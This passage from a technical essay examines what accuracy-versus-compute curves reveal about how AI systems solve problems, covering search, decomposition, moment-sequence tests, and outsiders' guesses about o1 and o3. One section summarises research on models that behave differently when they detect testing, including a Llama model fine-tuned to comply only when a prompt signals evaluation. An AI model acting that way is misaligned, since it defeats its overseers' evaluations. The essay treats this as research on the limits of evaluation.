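which shrinks exponentially. A restarted search is simply repeated sampling in which every attempt is a short search. Counted in restarts, its curve is exactly 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and nothing in that curve shows that there is any search inside an attempt.

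Hoos (1999) disagreed with part of this in *Heavy-Tailed Behaviour in Randomised Systematic Search Algorithms for SAT?*. Hoos ran one of the same solvers on several kinds of problem, including the package problem, and found no true heavy tails. The chance of failure stayed level for long stretches, then dropped steeply as stagnated runs recovered. On one problem the curve followed a power law over about a tenfold range of run times, then fell faster, and 10,000 runs confirmed the drop. Hoos suspected that Gomes and colleagues had used a different noise setting and stopped measuring too early. A mixture of up to six near-exponential curves, fitted by hand, described the data well.

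Gomes and colleagues concede that the tail cannot extend forever if the search must finish, but they defend the power law as a good approximation over the range that matters in practice. Hoos in turn calls the contrary results "not entirely conclusive" and agrees that restarts help, since any kind of stagnation is enough to make them useful. These researchers had the source code and could run it thousands of times on one problem, but they still disagreed about the shape of the resulting curve.

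### Solving a task in parts

Decomposition can change a curve far more than either kind of search. Suppose a task has four parts, a model solves each part in 10% of its tries, and a try at one part uses a quarter of the compute of a full attempt. Without checks along the way, a full attempt succeeds only if all four parts are right, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. If a program instead checks each part and retries only the part that failed, each part takes 10 tries on average. The whole task then uses as much compute as 4 × 10 × ¼ = 10 full attempts on average, instead of 10,000.

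A budget of *B* full attempts pays for 4*B* tries at single parts, and the task is complete once four of them have succeeded. The chance of finishing within the budget is therefore

$$P(B)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{4B}{i}\,0.1^{\,i}\,0.9^{\,4B-i}$$

| Budget in full attempts | Success without checks on parts | Success with each part checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 13% |
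| 10 | 0.1% | 58% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 96% |
| 50 | 0.5% | over 99.9% |

With a budget of one attempt, the two systems score the same because all four tries have to succeed. With larger budgets, the checked system's score rises much faster. Raising it from 10% to 90% takes about 3.6 times the budget, compared with about 22 times for repeated sampling on a single problem. The checked system's hazard rate of success rises from 0.01% on the fourth try at a part to nearly 5% on the fortieth, because a run that has lasted that long has usually finished some of the parts. This is the only pattern so far that no mixture of constant hazard rates can reproduce. Detecting it requires scores at several budgets, because the checked system's 58% with a budget of ten attempts is also what a model would score with ten independent attempts if each had an 8.2% chance of solving the whole task.

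The number of parts has little effect on how much work a system needs if it checks each part. With *n* equal parts and a success rate of *q* on each, the system needs an average of 1/*q* full attempts with checks and 1/*q*^*n* without.

Nearly all of this gain depends on the checks. If a program can check only the finished whole, and no part needs the answer to another, it can still make ten tries at every part and test all 10,000 combinations. The correct combination is among them 18% of the time. Running that many tests is worthwhile for a combination lock but not for a proof that a person has to read. Suppose instead that the program can check each part, but the check accepts every right answer and also a tenth of the wrong ones. An accepted part is then right only 53% of the time, and all four are right in 8% of cases. Even a check that accepts only 1% of wrong answers leaves 29% of the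 finished tasks wrong. More tries do not help, because the program stops working on a part once it accepts an answer.

The split can also be wrong. In the maze, two people who divide the work at the wrong fork may both find routes that pass their own checks but do not meet. More work on the halves won't fix this. If the split is wrong for 30% of a benchmark's problems, the curve climbs steeply and stops at 70%, unless the system detects the error and divides the task differently.

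A vote can sometimes replace the check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into single steps and, at each one, samples a language model until one answer leads by *k* votes. The chance of a wrong answer winning shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. If the model is right 90% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, that chance is about (1/9)^*k*. A lead of eight votes would then get the system through a million steps without error about 98% of the time. Without votes, even a model that was right on 99.9% of steps would have practically no chance of finishing without error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the expected number of samples grows slightly faster than the number of steps. The method requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step.

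### Language models inside a search program

A language model's partial work is usually checked by a second model, which makes mistakes. Snell and colleagues measured the effect with PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model from 2023, on 500 competition mathematics problems. They compared beam search, which extends only the best-scoring partial solutions, with best-of-N, using the same scoring model and budget for both. Beam search did better at small budgets and slightly worse at large ones. Lookahead search, which spends extra compute on judging each step, generally did worse than both.

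Beam search and best-of-N performed similarly on average, but which did better depended on the difficulty of the problem. Snell and colleagues compared them within each of five difficulty bins, at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions. In the two easiest bins, beam search got worse as its budget grew and best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth bins, beam search was consistently better, and in the hardest bin neither method made meaningful progress. They attribute the decline to a stronger search being better at finding whatever the scoring model wrongly rewards. Some of the solutions it chose repeated steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. By choosing the better method for each bin, they roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty.

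They also trained the model to revise its answers with up to four earlier attempts in view. The model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a vote or a scoring model had to pick an answer from each series of revisions. Even so, a series of revisions beat the same number of independent attempts. Easy questions gained most from revision alone, while the best results on harder questions came from several separate series.

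*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports a larger crossing in coverage than in the accuracy of one selected answer, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, small models from 2023 and 2024. On school arithmetic, a beam search that scored each step had over 20 percentage points more coverage than repeated sampling when each produced one finished solution. By 16 solutions the search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on school arithmetic and nearly 30 on competition mathematics. With a second scoring model, which estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer from each partial solution, the search lost its lead on competition mathematics by the fourth solution and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

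The horizontal axis makes the beam search look more efficient than it is, because Yu and colleagues count finished solutions rather than compute. For every solution it kept, the search wrote eight candidates at each step. Part of its early lead over repeated sampling therefore comes from extra compute, and at 32 solutions it lost despite using several times more.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues took the problems the search failed to solve and completed its partial solutions many times, checking which could still lead to a right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the search had at some step held partial solutions that could succeed and discarded them all. Choosing partly at random, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring candidates, made selection more accurate. Repeated sampling avoids this failure because it discards nothing until the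 end.

The two studies used different measures, which may explain why their results on difficulty seem to conflict. Snell and colleagues found that search helped most on fairly hard problems, while Yu and colleagues found that its disadvantage at 32 solutions was generally larger on the harder levels. Varied answers raise coverage, and beam search produces less varied answers of better average quality. With a single finished solution, where variety doesn't matter, Yu and colleagues also found the largest gains at middling difficulty.

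All these models are old, and none is a modern reasoning model. A better scoring model would move the crossing point and might remove it, so we can infer little about current systems from the budgets at which search lost its lead. But the results still show that a genuine search can produce a curve that flattens or falls. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found the same with another algorithm in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*. They used a tree search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, and accuracy dropped as the budget grew, both on school arithmetic and on a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers. They then kept the tree search, the language model and its training, but changed how the search divided its budget among branches, mainly by dropping the weaker half of the candidates in successive rounds. Accuracy now rose with the budget, to 58.4% on the arithmetic and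 85.3% on the puzzle. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, also lists misleading scores as a reason why more search can lower accuracy.

A model can also carry out the search in its own text, with no program to manage the branches. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models, of 17 and 38 million parameters, on hard Sudoku and on CountDown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For each puzzle, one model learned from records of backtracking searches, including the dead ends, and wrote out its own search. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts, which a perfect checker tested.

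On both puzzles, the accuracy of the model that sampled independently rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, while the curve of the model that searched bent downwards. Yet at equal compute, sampling was more accurate on CountDown and search was more accurate on Sudoku, so the shape of the curve did not indicate which method was better. Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the bend. As the text grows, the model may lose track of what it has already tried, and each new token also takes more compute to produce. The second reason would bend the curve even if the model searched perfectly.

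## What an aggregate curve rules out and what it leaves open

Independent sampling can produce many of the same curves as real search programs, but not every curve. In 1921 Felix Hausdorff proved a theorem that determines which curves it can produce when the verifier is perfect. A curve that violates the theorem's condition rules out independent sampling, but one that meets it is usually compatible with many other processes as well as independent sampling.

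### The condition on the curve

Let *u*ₙ be the share of problems still unsolved after *n* independent attempts at each. This is one minus coverage, so

$$u_n=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right]$$

where *p* is a problem's success rate and the average runs over the problems. Mathematicians call a sequence of this kind a moment sequence. Gnedin and Pitman (2008), in *Moments of convex distribution functions and completely alternating sequences*, state Hausdorff's theorem in terms of repeated differences:

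$$\nabla u_n=u_n-u_{n+1},\qquad \nabla^{j}u_n=\nabla^{j-1}u_n-\nabla^{j-1}u_{n+1}$$

A sequence that starts at *u*₀ = 1 has the averaged form above, for some spread of success rates, if and only if none of these differences is negative, for any *j* and *n*. (Subtracting the earlier term from the later one instead gives differences that alternate in sign, which is another common way to put the condition.)

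Half of the theorem is easy to see. Under independent sampling,

$$\nabla^{j}u_n=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\,p^{\,j}\right]$$

which is the chance that *n* attempts in a row fail and the next *j* all succeed. A chance cannot be negative. Hausdorff's achievement was the converse, that any sequence passing all these checks comes from some spread of success rates, and from only one.

With *j* = 1 the condition says that coverage never falls. With *j* = 2 it says that each extra attempt adds no more than the one before, and with *j* = 3 that the gains shrink by less and less. A further consequence concerns the hazard rate of success, 1 − *u*ₙ₊₁/*u*ₙ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

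$$u_{n+1}^2\le u_n\,u_{n+2}$$

so the hazard rate can stay level or fall from one attempt to the next, but it can never rise. The checked four-part task of the previous section fails at once, because the first full attempt's worth of compute adds 0.01 percentage points and the second adds about 0.5.

On a short curve, the hazard rate (the share of remaining problems solved on each attempt) gives a stricter test than the differences between points. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) gives the example of a sequence that begins 1, ½, ε. Its differences are non-negative for any ε up to ½, yet it can continue as a moment sequence only if ε is at least ¼. Suppose a system leaves 50% of problems unsolved after one attempt and 20% after two. Its gains shrink from 50 points to 30, so it passes the difference test. But its hazard rate rises from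 50% to 60%, which no mixture of constant success rates can produce.

Both tests apply to curves plotted against a plain count of attempts. On the usual logarithmic axis, an upward bend is not evidence of anything, since even the random walker in the maze gains 13 points between the first and tenth attempts and 65 between the tenth and hundredth.

### Three solvers with the same curve

An evaluator can conclude very little about mechanism from a curve that passes. Suppose coverage after *n* attempts is *n*/(*n* + 1), so that a system solves half the problems on the first attempt, two thirds within two and 91% within ten. At least three quite different solvers produce exactly this curve.

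| Solver | The benchmark it faces | Its chance of success on the next attempt at one unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses independently | Success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Stays the same |
| Guesses, but never repeats a failed answer | Problems with different numbers of possible answers | Rises |
| Becomes more attached to its mistakes | Problems that are all alike | Falls: ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on |

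The solver that never repeats itself is the maze walker who crosses off failed routes. If a problem has *N* equally likely answers, the probability that this solver hasn't found the right one after *n* attempts is 1 − *n*/*N*, and it must succeed by the *N*-th. Its hazard rate therefore rises on every problem that has more than one possible answer. The solver produces exactly the curve above if a third of the problems have one possible answer, a sixth have two, a tenth have three, and in general a share 2/((*N* + 1)(*N* + 2)) have *N*. The rise is hidden in the aggregate curve because problems with more possible answers stay unsolved for longer.

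The trick is not special to this curve. For any curve that independent sampling can produce and that eventually reaches 100%, the solver with a memory matches it if the share of problems with *N* possible answers is

$$w_N=N\left(u_{N-1}-2u_N+u_{N+1}\right)$$

The bracket is a second difference, so Hausdorff's condition guarantees that these shares are never negative. They also add up to 1. A curve that passes the test is therefore no more evidence for a solver without memory than for one with memory. To choose between them, an evaluator needs information about the problems beyond what the curve provides.

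A failed test is more informative, but it shows only that at least one of several assumptions is false. The attempts may share information, as in search or decomposition, or they may be independent but unequal, for instance because a developer used a better prompt for the later ones. If the score falls, the cause may be an imperfect verifier, as it was for the falling scores in the section on sampling. Anyone who wants to conclude that the model searches has to rule out these other explanations first.

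### Trying the test on a real curve

Published coverage curves are often useless for this test because the standard estimator of pass@*k* ignores the order in which successes occurred. Each difference of the resulting curve is the probability that, if the recorded attempts were shuffled at random, the first *n* would be failures and the next *j* would be successes. A probability is never negative, so the curve satisfies the difference condition as far as it extends, whatever the real order was.

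The same estimator can also make the hazard rate appear to rise when it does not. If a problem is solved once in 10,000 attempts, its estimated coverage after *k* attempts is *k*/10,000. This is a straight line, along which the hazard rate climbs to 100% at the last attempt. A valid test needs the original order of the data, including the attempt or budget at which each run first succeeded.

Evaluators also tend to measure a few budgets, each several times larger than the last. With gaps this wide, coverage can accelerate a great deal on a logarithmic axis even under independent sampling. Suppose coverage is 10% at one attempt, 20% at ten and 75% at a hundred, so that the gain per tenfold increase jumps from 10 points to 55. Independent sampling produces these scores if the model always solves about 9% of the problems and has a 1.3% chance per attempt on each of the others. Given the first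 two scores, only a score above about 75% at a hundred attempts would be inconsistent with independent sampling.

Noise weakens the test further, especially for the higher differences. The fourth difference combines five neighbouring points with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. If each point has an independent error of one percentage point, the fourth difference has an error of more than eight percentage points. In practice, only the first few differences and the hazard rate are worth checking.

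Plotting coverage against token count can also make independent guesses look like a search that improves as it goes. Suppose a model needs 2,000 tokens to write any answer and each answer has a 20% chance of being right. Its coverage is 0% at 1,000 tokens, 20% at 2,000, still 20% at 3,000, and 36% at 4,000. The hazard rate rises from zero to 20% even though the model only makes independent guesses. On a benchmark where some answers take longer than others, these steps combine into a smooth curve that starts flat and then steepens, as a reader might expect from a search that improves. The UK AI Security Institute's token curves must start this way for any task that takes a minimum amount of work.

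Counting complete attempts removes the problem when attempts are separate, but a single long chain of thought has no complete attempts to count. Its hazard rate could rise early in the run just because the task can't be finished in so few tokens. The rise is evidence about mechanism only if it continues well beyond the length of an ordinary complete answer.

### More parts or easier problems

We cannot identify decomposition from a curve's slope alone, even though it changes the curve more than any other mechanism in the previous section. A narrower range of problems has the same effect on the slope as splitting each problem into parts.

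Suppose a single unchecked attempt solves a whole task with probability *P*, and that across the benchmark *P* is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over *L* orders of magnitude, from 10^(−*L*) to 1. A solver splits every task into *S* equal parts, checks each one perfectly, and retries only the parts that failed. A part then succeeds with probability *q* = *P*^(1/*S*), and the whole task takes about 1/*q* full attempts' worth of compute. On the logarithmic scale,

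$$\log_{10}\frac{1}{q}=\frac{1}{S}\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{P}$$

The required budgets are therefore spread evenly over only *L*/*S* orders of magnitude. As the budget *B* grows through that range, coverage rises in a nearly straight line:

$$\text{coverage}(B)\approx\frac{S}{L}\,\log_{10}B+\text{constant}$$

The slope depends on *S* and *L* only through their ratio. A solver that splits each problem into four checked parts approaches a slope of one third, or 33 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, on a benchmark that spans twelve orders of magnitude. A solver that never splits problems approaches the same slope on a benchmark that spans three orders of magnitude.

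| Budget in full attempts | Whole tasks only, three orders of magnitude | Four checked parts, twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 42% | 35% |
| 100 | 74% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 98% |

Between 10 and 100 attempts, the two curves gain 31 and 33 points. The four-part curve is a little lower in the middle, as if it were the other curve shifted right by a factor of about 1.6. That shift doesn't help tell them apart, because slightly harder problems or attempts that use slightly more resources would cause it too.

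Only the left-hand end of the curve reveals the decomposition. The model solves 3.6% of the tasks with a budget of one attempt and another 9 points with a budget of two, and this rise in the hazard rate rules out independent sampling. An evaluator who measured no budgets between one and ten would have to rely on a very small discrepancy. If the first score were 4.3% instead of 3.6%, a difference of less than one task on a 100-task benchmark, the average hazard rate would no longer rise between those points.

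Measuring pass@1 separately for each problem distinguishes the two solvers. An evaluator can run each solver 1,000 times on every problem, starting from scratch each time with a budget of one attempt. The evaluator can then use the success rate on each problem to calculate how well independent sampling would do, and compare that with the solver's results when it spends the whole budget in its own way. For the solver that works on whole tasks, the 1,000 fresh starts reach 97%, the same as its curve. For the four-part solver they reach only 27%, against 98% on its curve, because half of its tasks have a single-attempt success rate below one in a million.

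*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting such measurements as a curve that plots the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ, for each τ between 0 and 1. It proves that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. The weights shift towards small τ as *k* grows, so pass@k at large *k* mostly measures whether the model has any chance of solving a problem. In the example above, the share of tasks with a success rate of at least 1% is two thirds on the narrow benchmark and one sixth on the wide one, a difference the slopes do not show.

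A thousand failures show only that a success rate is probably below about 0.3%, which is enough here but would not measure the true range. A curve far above the prediction from fresh starts shows that the system carries something useful from one part of its budget to the next, but not what it carries. The system might, for example, keep parts it has already checked or remember dead ends in a search.

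### How general the problem is

Two mechanisms are observationally equivalent with respect to a set of measurements if they predict the same data for every measurement in the set. Psychologists encountered a well-known case when they tried to use response times to tell serial from parallel processing. In 1956, Edward Moore proved a theorem about machines that have finitely many internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them, and that an experimenter can probe only by feeding them inputs and recording the outputs. For any such machine and any finite experiment, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from it.

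*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains the proof. The rule that an experimenter infers from the recorded transitions may be the machine's complete rule or only part of a larger machine's rule. For example, a vending machine that works properly for a thousand coins may have been built to keep the next coin and dispense nothing. A finite set of observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states but never a maximum. The argument assumes that the experimenter does not already know an upper limit on the machine's size, and Fields stresses that it does not stop anyone from building and testing models of the machine.

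Moore's theorem concerns what a machine might do in situations that nobody has tried. The weakness of aggregate curves is easier to avoid, because the solver that crosses off answers and the solver that doesn't already behave differently in the runs that produce the curve. Averaging discards that difference.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a result closer to Moore's about whether tests can establish that a language model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in all situations. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only finitely many situations, that a model's behaviour may depend on cues that it is being tested, and that two possible models act identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to those situations can tell the two models apart, because each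 possible record is as probable under one model as under the other.

Most of the conclusion follows from the last assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. To show that such a model can exist, the paper describes a small Llama model fine-tuned to comply when its prompt explicitly signals an evaluation. It also proves that the less a model's inputs reveal about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between testing and use. The lesson for claims about mechanism is that a good benchmark score cannot show that the process behind it would carry over to other tasks.

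Sometimes the problem is the kind of measurement, not the amount. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that change an input and observe how the output responds. In its example, a model is given a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and reports the droplet's speed. The right answer depends on how far the droplet moves in the picture, the length the ruler's marks represent, and the frame rate given in the prompt.

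If the evaluator relabels the ruler so that each mark stands for twice the length, the reported speed should double. The answer will stay the same if the model tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler, or if it ignores the video and always reports the same speed. The evaluator can't distinguish these two models with this test, but can do so by enlarging the whole picture, including the ruler. The correct speed and the constant answer stay the same, while the model that only tracks the droplet reports a higher speed.

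The theorem generalises this. Suppose the output is a product of powers of *n* inputs, where the exponent θᵢ measures how strongly the model relies on input *i*. Multiplying each input by a factor *a*ᵢ changes the output by a ratio *r* with

$$\log r=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\log a_i$$

Each test gives one linear equation, so determining all *n* exponents takes at least *n* independent tests. Strengthening an existing test, say by multiplying the ruler's scale by 100 instead of 2, gives the same equation.

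The assumption about products of powers is strong. Khanbayov and colleagues tested three vision-language models and could not distinguish any of them from the same model told to ignore the video. For the one model that went through all three kinds of test, two relabellings of the ruler implied exponents of opposite sign, so no single set of exponents described it. The counting argument still applies loosely to aggregate curves. The three solvers with coverage *n*/(*n* + 1) agree at every budget, so extending their curves from a thousand attempts to a million would not distinguish them.

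*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about detectors that edit a model's chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. If reasoning that produces the answer and reasoning that merely accompanies it respond identically to every such edit, no detector that relies only on those responses can tell them apart. Stated this way, the result is close to a definition of observational equivalence. Its practical value depends on how often real models contain such pairs, which the theorem does not establish.

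Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, finds the same looseness in curves of another type, which plot a model's remaining error against the resources spent on training it. In Wang's idealised model, a task consists of infinitely many separate components, and the *j*-th most important contributes an error of about *j*^(−*b*), with *b* greater than 1, until the system learns it. A system may learn the components out of order. If *N* is the number of learning steps, let the unbroken run of components learned from the top grow like *N*^ρ. Then the error can fall as *N*^(−α) for any exponent in the range

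$$\rho(b-1)\le\alpha\le\min(b-1,\;\rho b)$$

With *b* = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the exponent can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how many components the system learns beyond the first gap. Conversely, an observed exponent of 0.40 fits any ρ from 0.25 to about 0.67, so the slope does not determine the order of learning. The proof assumes that components do not interfere with each other and that the system learns each one perfectly in a single step, so it shows limits in principle on what can be inferred from a slope, but not how large those limits are in real networks.

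### What richer measurements can settle

All of these results assume a fixed set of measurements, but an evaluator can add more. This is a good reason to doubt that mechanisms are unknowable from the outside. A further experiment would rule out Moore's rival machines, and each independent test in the droplet example removes one dimension from the set of models that fit the data.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* shows how quickly the set can shrink in a favourable case. It uses public data from Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Based on those data, 3.1% of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Given an unlimited supply of problems with the same mix of success rates, 16 attempts per problem would only place that figure between 0.003% and 7.6%, while 64 attempts would place it between 3.08% and 3.19%.

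Results from a fixed number of attempts per problem may not show how the unsolved share falls with more attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* constructs two distributions of problem difficulty that give identical results for 64 attempts per problem, however many problems there are. The unsolved share falls as 1/(*k* + 1) in one, where *k* is the number of attempts, and eventually falls exponentially in the other. A similar construction gives two distributions whose unsolved shares eventually fall as 1/*k* and as 1/*k*², so a fixed number of attempts per problem does not determine the exponent of the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues explained.

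These calculations also assume that attempts are independent. An evaluator can learn more about the spread of difficulty by running more attempts per problem, but cannot test this assumption if the record contains only the number of successes. To test it, the evaluator needs to know when each success came, or how the score changes when the same compute is used for fresh starts instead of one continuous run.

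How freely a rival explanation can be adjusted to fit the curve matters as much as the number of measurements. Independent sampling could match the four-part solver's slope because nobody had measured the difficulty of the tasks, so any range of difficulty could be assumed. Once the evaluator knows the single-attempt success rate on each task, those rates replace the assumed ones, and in the example independent sampling then predicts 27% where the system scores 98%. Similarly, the solver that never repeats a failed answer appears memoryless only with a particular mix of problem sizes. If every problem had exactly 64 possible answers, its rising hazard rate would be plain.

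Measuring inputs and outputs cannot remove all ambiguity, because two different processes can give the same answers using the same resources on every problem. Evidence from inside the network can help in these cases, but it can be unstable, and more than one circuit may fit the same internal measurements. Mohammad and colleagues built a detector that their own theorem does not cover, because it reads a model's hidden states. The detector had to withhold judgement on 51% of the reasoning traces to maintain its statistical guarantee, and over 80% of the instability they found in such detectors came from random seeds.

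## What outsiders inferred from the o1 and o3 curves

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, many outsiders guessed how it reasoned. They had only a curve, a few paragraphs of description and some sample output to go on. OpenAI and others have since disclosed part of the answer, so we can check how accurate those guesses were.

### A plot without a scale

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against training compute in one scatter plot and against the compute spent on answering in another. Both compute axes are logarithmic. In the second plot, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line from roughly 20% to 80% over what looks like about a hundredfold increase in compute.

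OpenAI put no numbers or units on the compute axes and did not explain how it had varied the compute. It might have told the model to think for longer, run several attempts at once, or sorted finished answers by length. The vertical axis is labelled "pass@1 accuracy", which suggests one answer per problem but does not show how the system produced it.

In the same announcement, OpenAI gave three scores with known sample counts. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with a single sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring model ranked 1,000 samples. These scores show how much repeated sampling raised o1's score, but not what happened within a single sample. Reading the chain of thought might have helped, but OpenAI hid it from users. It published a few examples from o1-preview, an early version, and otherwise showed only a summary written by the model.

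### The suspects

From the first day, many outsiders guessed that o1 used search. In a chat among theorem-proving researchers, archived as *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), Jason Rute found o1's approach "very reminiscent" of formal theorem proving, which combines search when answering with self-improvement through reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, here the ones that reach a correct answer.) A day later, ARC Prize speculated in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI was applying "search or backtracking" to the reasoning tokens. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, proposed in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that the model used a shallow search, with a verifier judging candidates for each reasoning step while the model was answering.

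The most systematic attempt came from Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides based on published research, conversations with experts and rumours from social media. They listed four suspects:

- *Guess and check.* The developer samples many chains of thought, keeps those that reach a correct answer, and trains the model on them. This is simple and had worked before, but Rush and Ritter saw no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or to correct itself.
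- *Process rewards.* A second model scores intermediate steps and guides the sampling. Such guidance was known to help, but the guide and the generator would somehow have to merge into one chain of thought.
- *Search in the style of AlphaZero*, the game-playing program. A guided search finds good solutions, and the developer trains both the guide and the generator on the results. This had a famous success behind it, but it was complex and costly, and comments from OpenAI counted against it.
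- *Learning to correct.* The developer starts from a failed chain, searches for a successful correction, and trains the model on the whole sequence, mistake included. This would explain the backtracking in OpenAI's examples, though there was little experimental evidence for it.

All four mainly describe training. A developer could run a large tree search during training and still release a model that writes a single chain of thought, so whether o1 "uses search" could have one answer for training and another for the released model. Rush and Ritter drew their clues largely from OpenAI's wording and the published chains of thought, and very little from the shape of the curve.

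Lambert had changed his mind by December. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued that OpenAI could have produced the plot without search. It could have sampled several ordinary answers to each problem, sorted them into bins by the number of tokens used, and plotted the average score in each bin. That would give a score-versus-compute curve even if nobody had controlled how long the model thought.

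This is possible but harder than it sounds. Models tend to write more on harder problems, so carelessly binning answers by length should produce a falling curve. ARC Prize later saw this with o3, whose slower answers were more often wrong. Lambert noted that his version needs every problem to be well represented in every bin. Even then, longer answers to the same problem would have to be better for the curve to rise.

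### Simulating the plot with independent guesses

One reader of the plot tried a more direct check, which was to simulate repeated sampling and see what came out. The simulation has 100 questions of rising difficulty. On each run, the chance of answering question *i* correctly is

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(i-h)}}$$

where *h* is the question that the model gets right half the time and *k* sets how quickly the questions get harder. The model makes *N* independent runs, and a perfect selector picks out a correct answer if there is one, so the expected score is simply coverage at *N* attempts.

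The simulation fixes the score for one run at 20%, to match the low end of OpenAI's plot. Choosing *k* then determines *h*, so *k* is the only parameter left to adjust. Working the formula through for two values of *k* gives these scores:

| Runs | Score with *k* = 0.1 | Score with *k* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 34% | 41% |
| 10 | 47% | 65% |
| 30 | 58% | 84% |
| 100 | 70% | 97% |

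Between about 20% and 80%, the scores in both columns rise almost linearly with log *N*, for the reason given in the section on independent sampling. The smaller *k* gives the steeper line because it makes the questions more similar in difficulty. With *k* = 0.05, the model solves even the hardest question about once in 80 runs, compared with about once in 3,300 for *k* = 0.1. OpenAI's points rise at a rate between those of the two columns.

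The simulation also covered a model that splits each task into *S* subtasks and checks each one perfectly. The line became about *S* times steeper, with a slight curve. A smaller *k* would steepen it just as well. The reader who ran the simulation also thought perfect splitting was unrealistic, because a real model would waste effort on useless subtasks, such as proving a true statement that does not help prove the theorem.

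The reader was right to conclude only that o1's score scaled *like* repeated sampling under these assumptions, and thought the model was probably doing something more complex. With the starting score fixed and *k* free, the simulation could match almost any moderate slope, so the match is weak evidence for sampling. It is much better evidence that the straight line did not require search.

The simulated example had a real counterpart. ARC Prize's September post, the one that speculated about search, pointed out that Ryan Greenblatt had already found a log-linear curve on ARC-AGI with an ordinary model. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 programs per puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's worked examples, reaching 43%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) made the same comparison with Brown and colleagues' coverage curves and concluded that the shape could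 hardly distinguish o1 from brute force. Its author still guessed that o1 was better than brute force, citing how long o1 had taken to develop, which is evidence from outside the curve.

OpenAI's other figures weaken one version of the sampling hypothesis. The simulation assumes a perfect selector, but an AIME answer is just a number, which a program can't check without the solution. Voting is a more realistic selector, and voting among 64 samples raised o1-preview from 44.6% to 56.7%, about 7 points for each tenfold increase in samples. The line in the plot climbs roughly 25 to 30 points per tenfold increase. If voting among complete attempts had produced that line, it would have had to work far better than it did for o1-preview. This argument depends on results with known sample counts, which the plot doesn't give.

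### Six samples and 1,024 samples

Three months later, outsiders were guessing again, now about o3. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-4o had scored 5% on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% for an early version of o3, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much compute.

François Chollet, who created the benchmark, wrote that "we can only speculate" about how o3 worked. He suggested that it searches through possible chains of thought, perhaps in a way similar to AlphaZero's tree search, with an evaluator model guiding the search. He had two main reasons. Earlier language models had failed at these puzzles however large they were, so he inferred that the method had changed. A single puzzle could also take tens of millions of tokens, which he attributed to the search exploring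 a vast number of paths and backtracking from some of them.

The token counts have a simpler explanation, at least in part. ARC Prize ran o3 at two settings that OpenAI chose, one with 6 samples per puzzle and the other with 1,024. Dividing the published token totals by the number of puzzles and samples gives the last two columns of this table.

| Puzzle set | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Tokens per sample |
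|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 56,000 |
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 56,000 |
| Public, 400 puzzles | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | 46,000 |
| Public, 400 puzzles | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | 23,000 |

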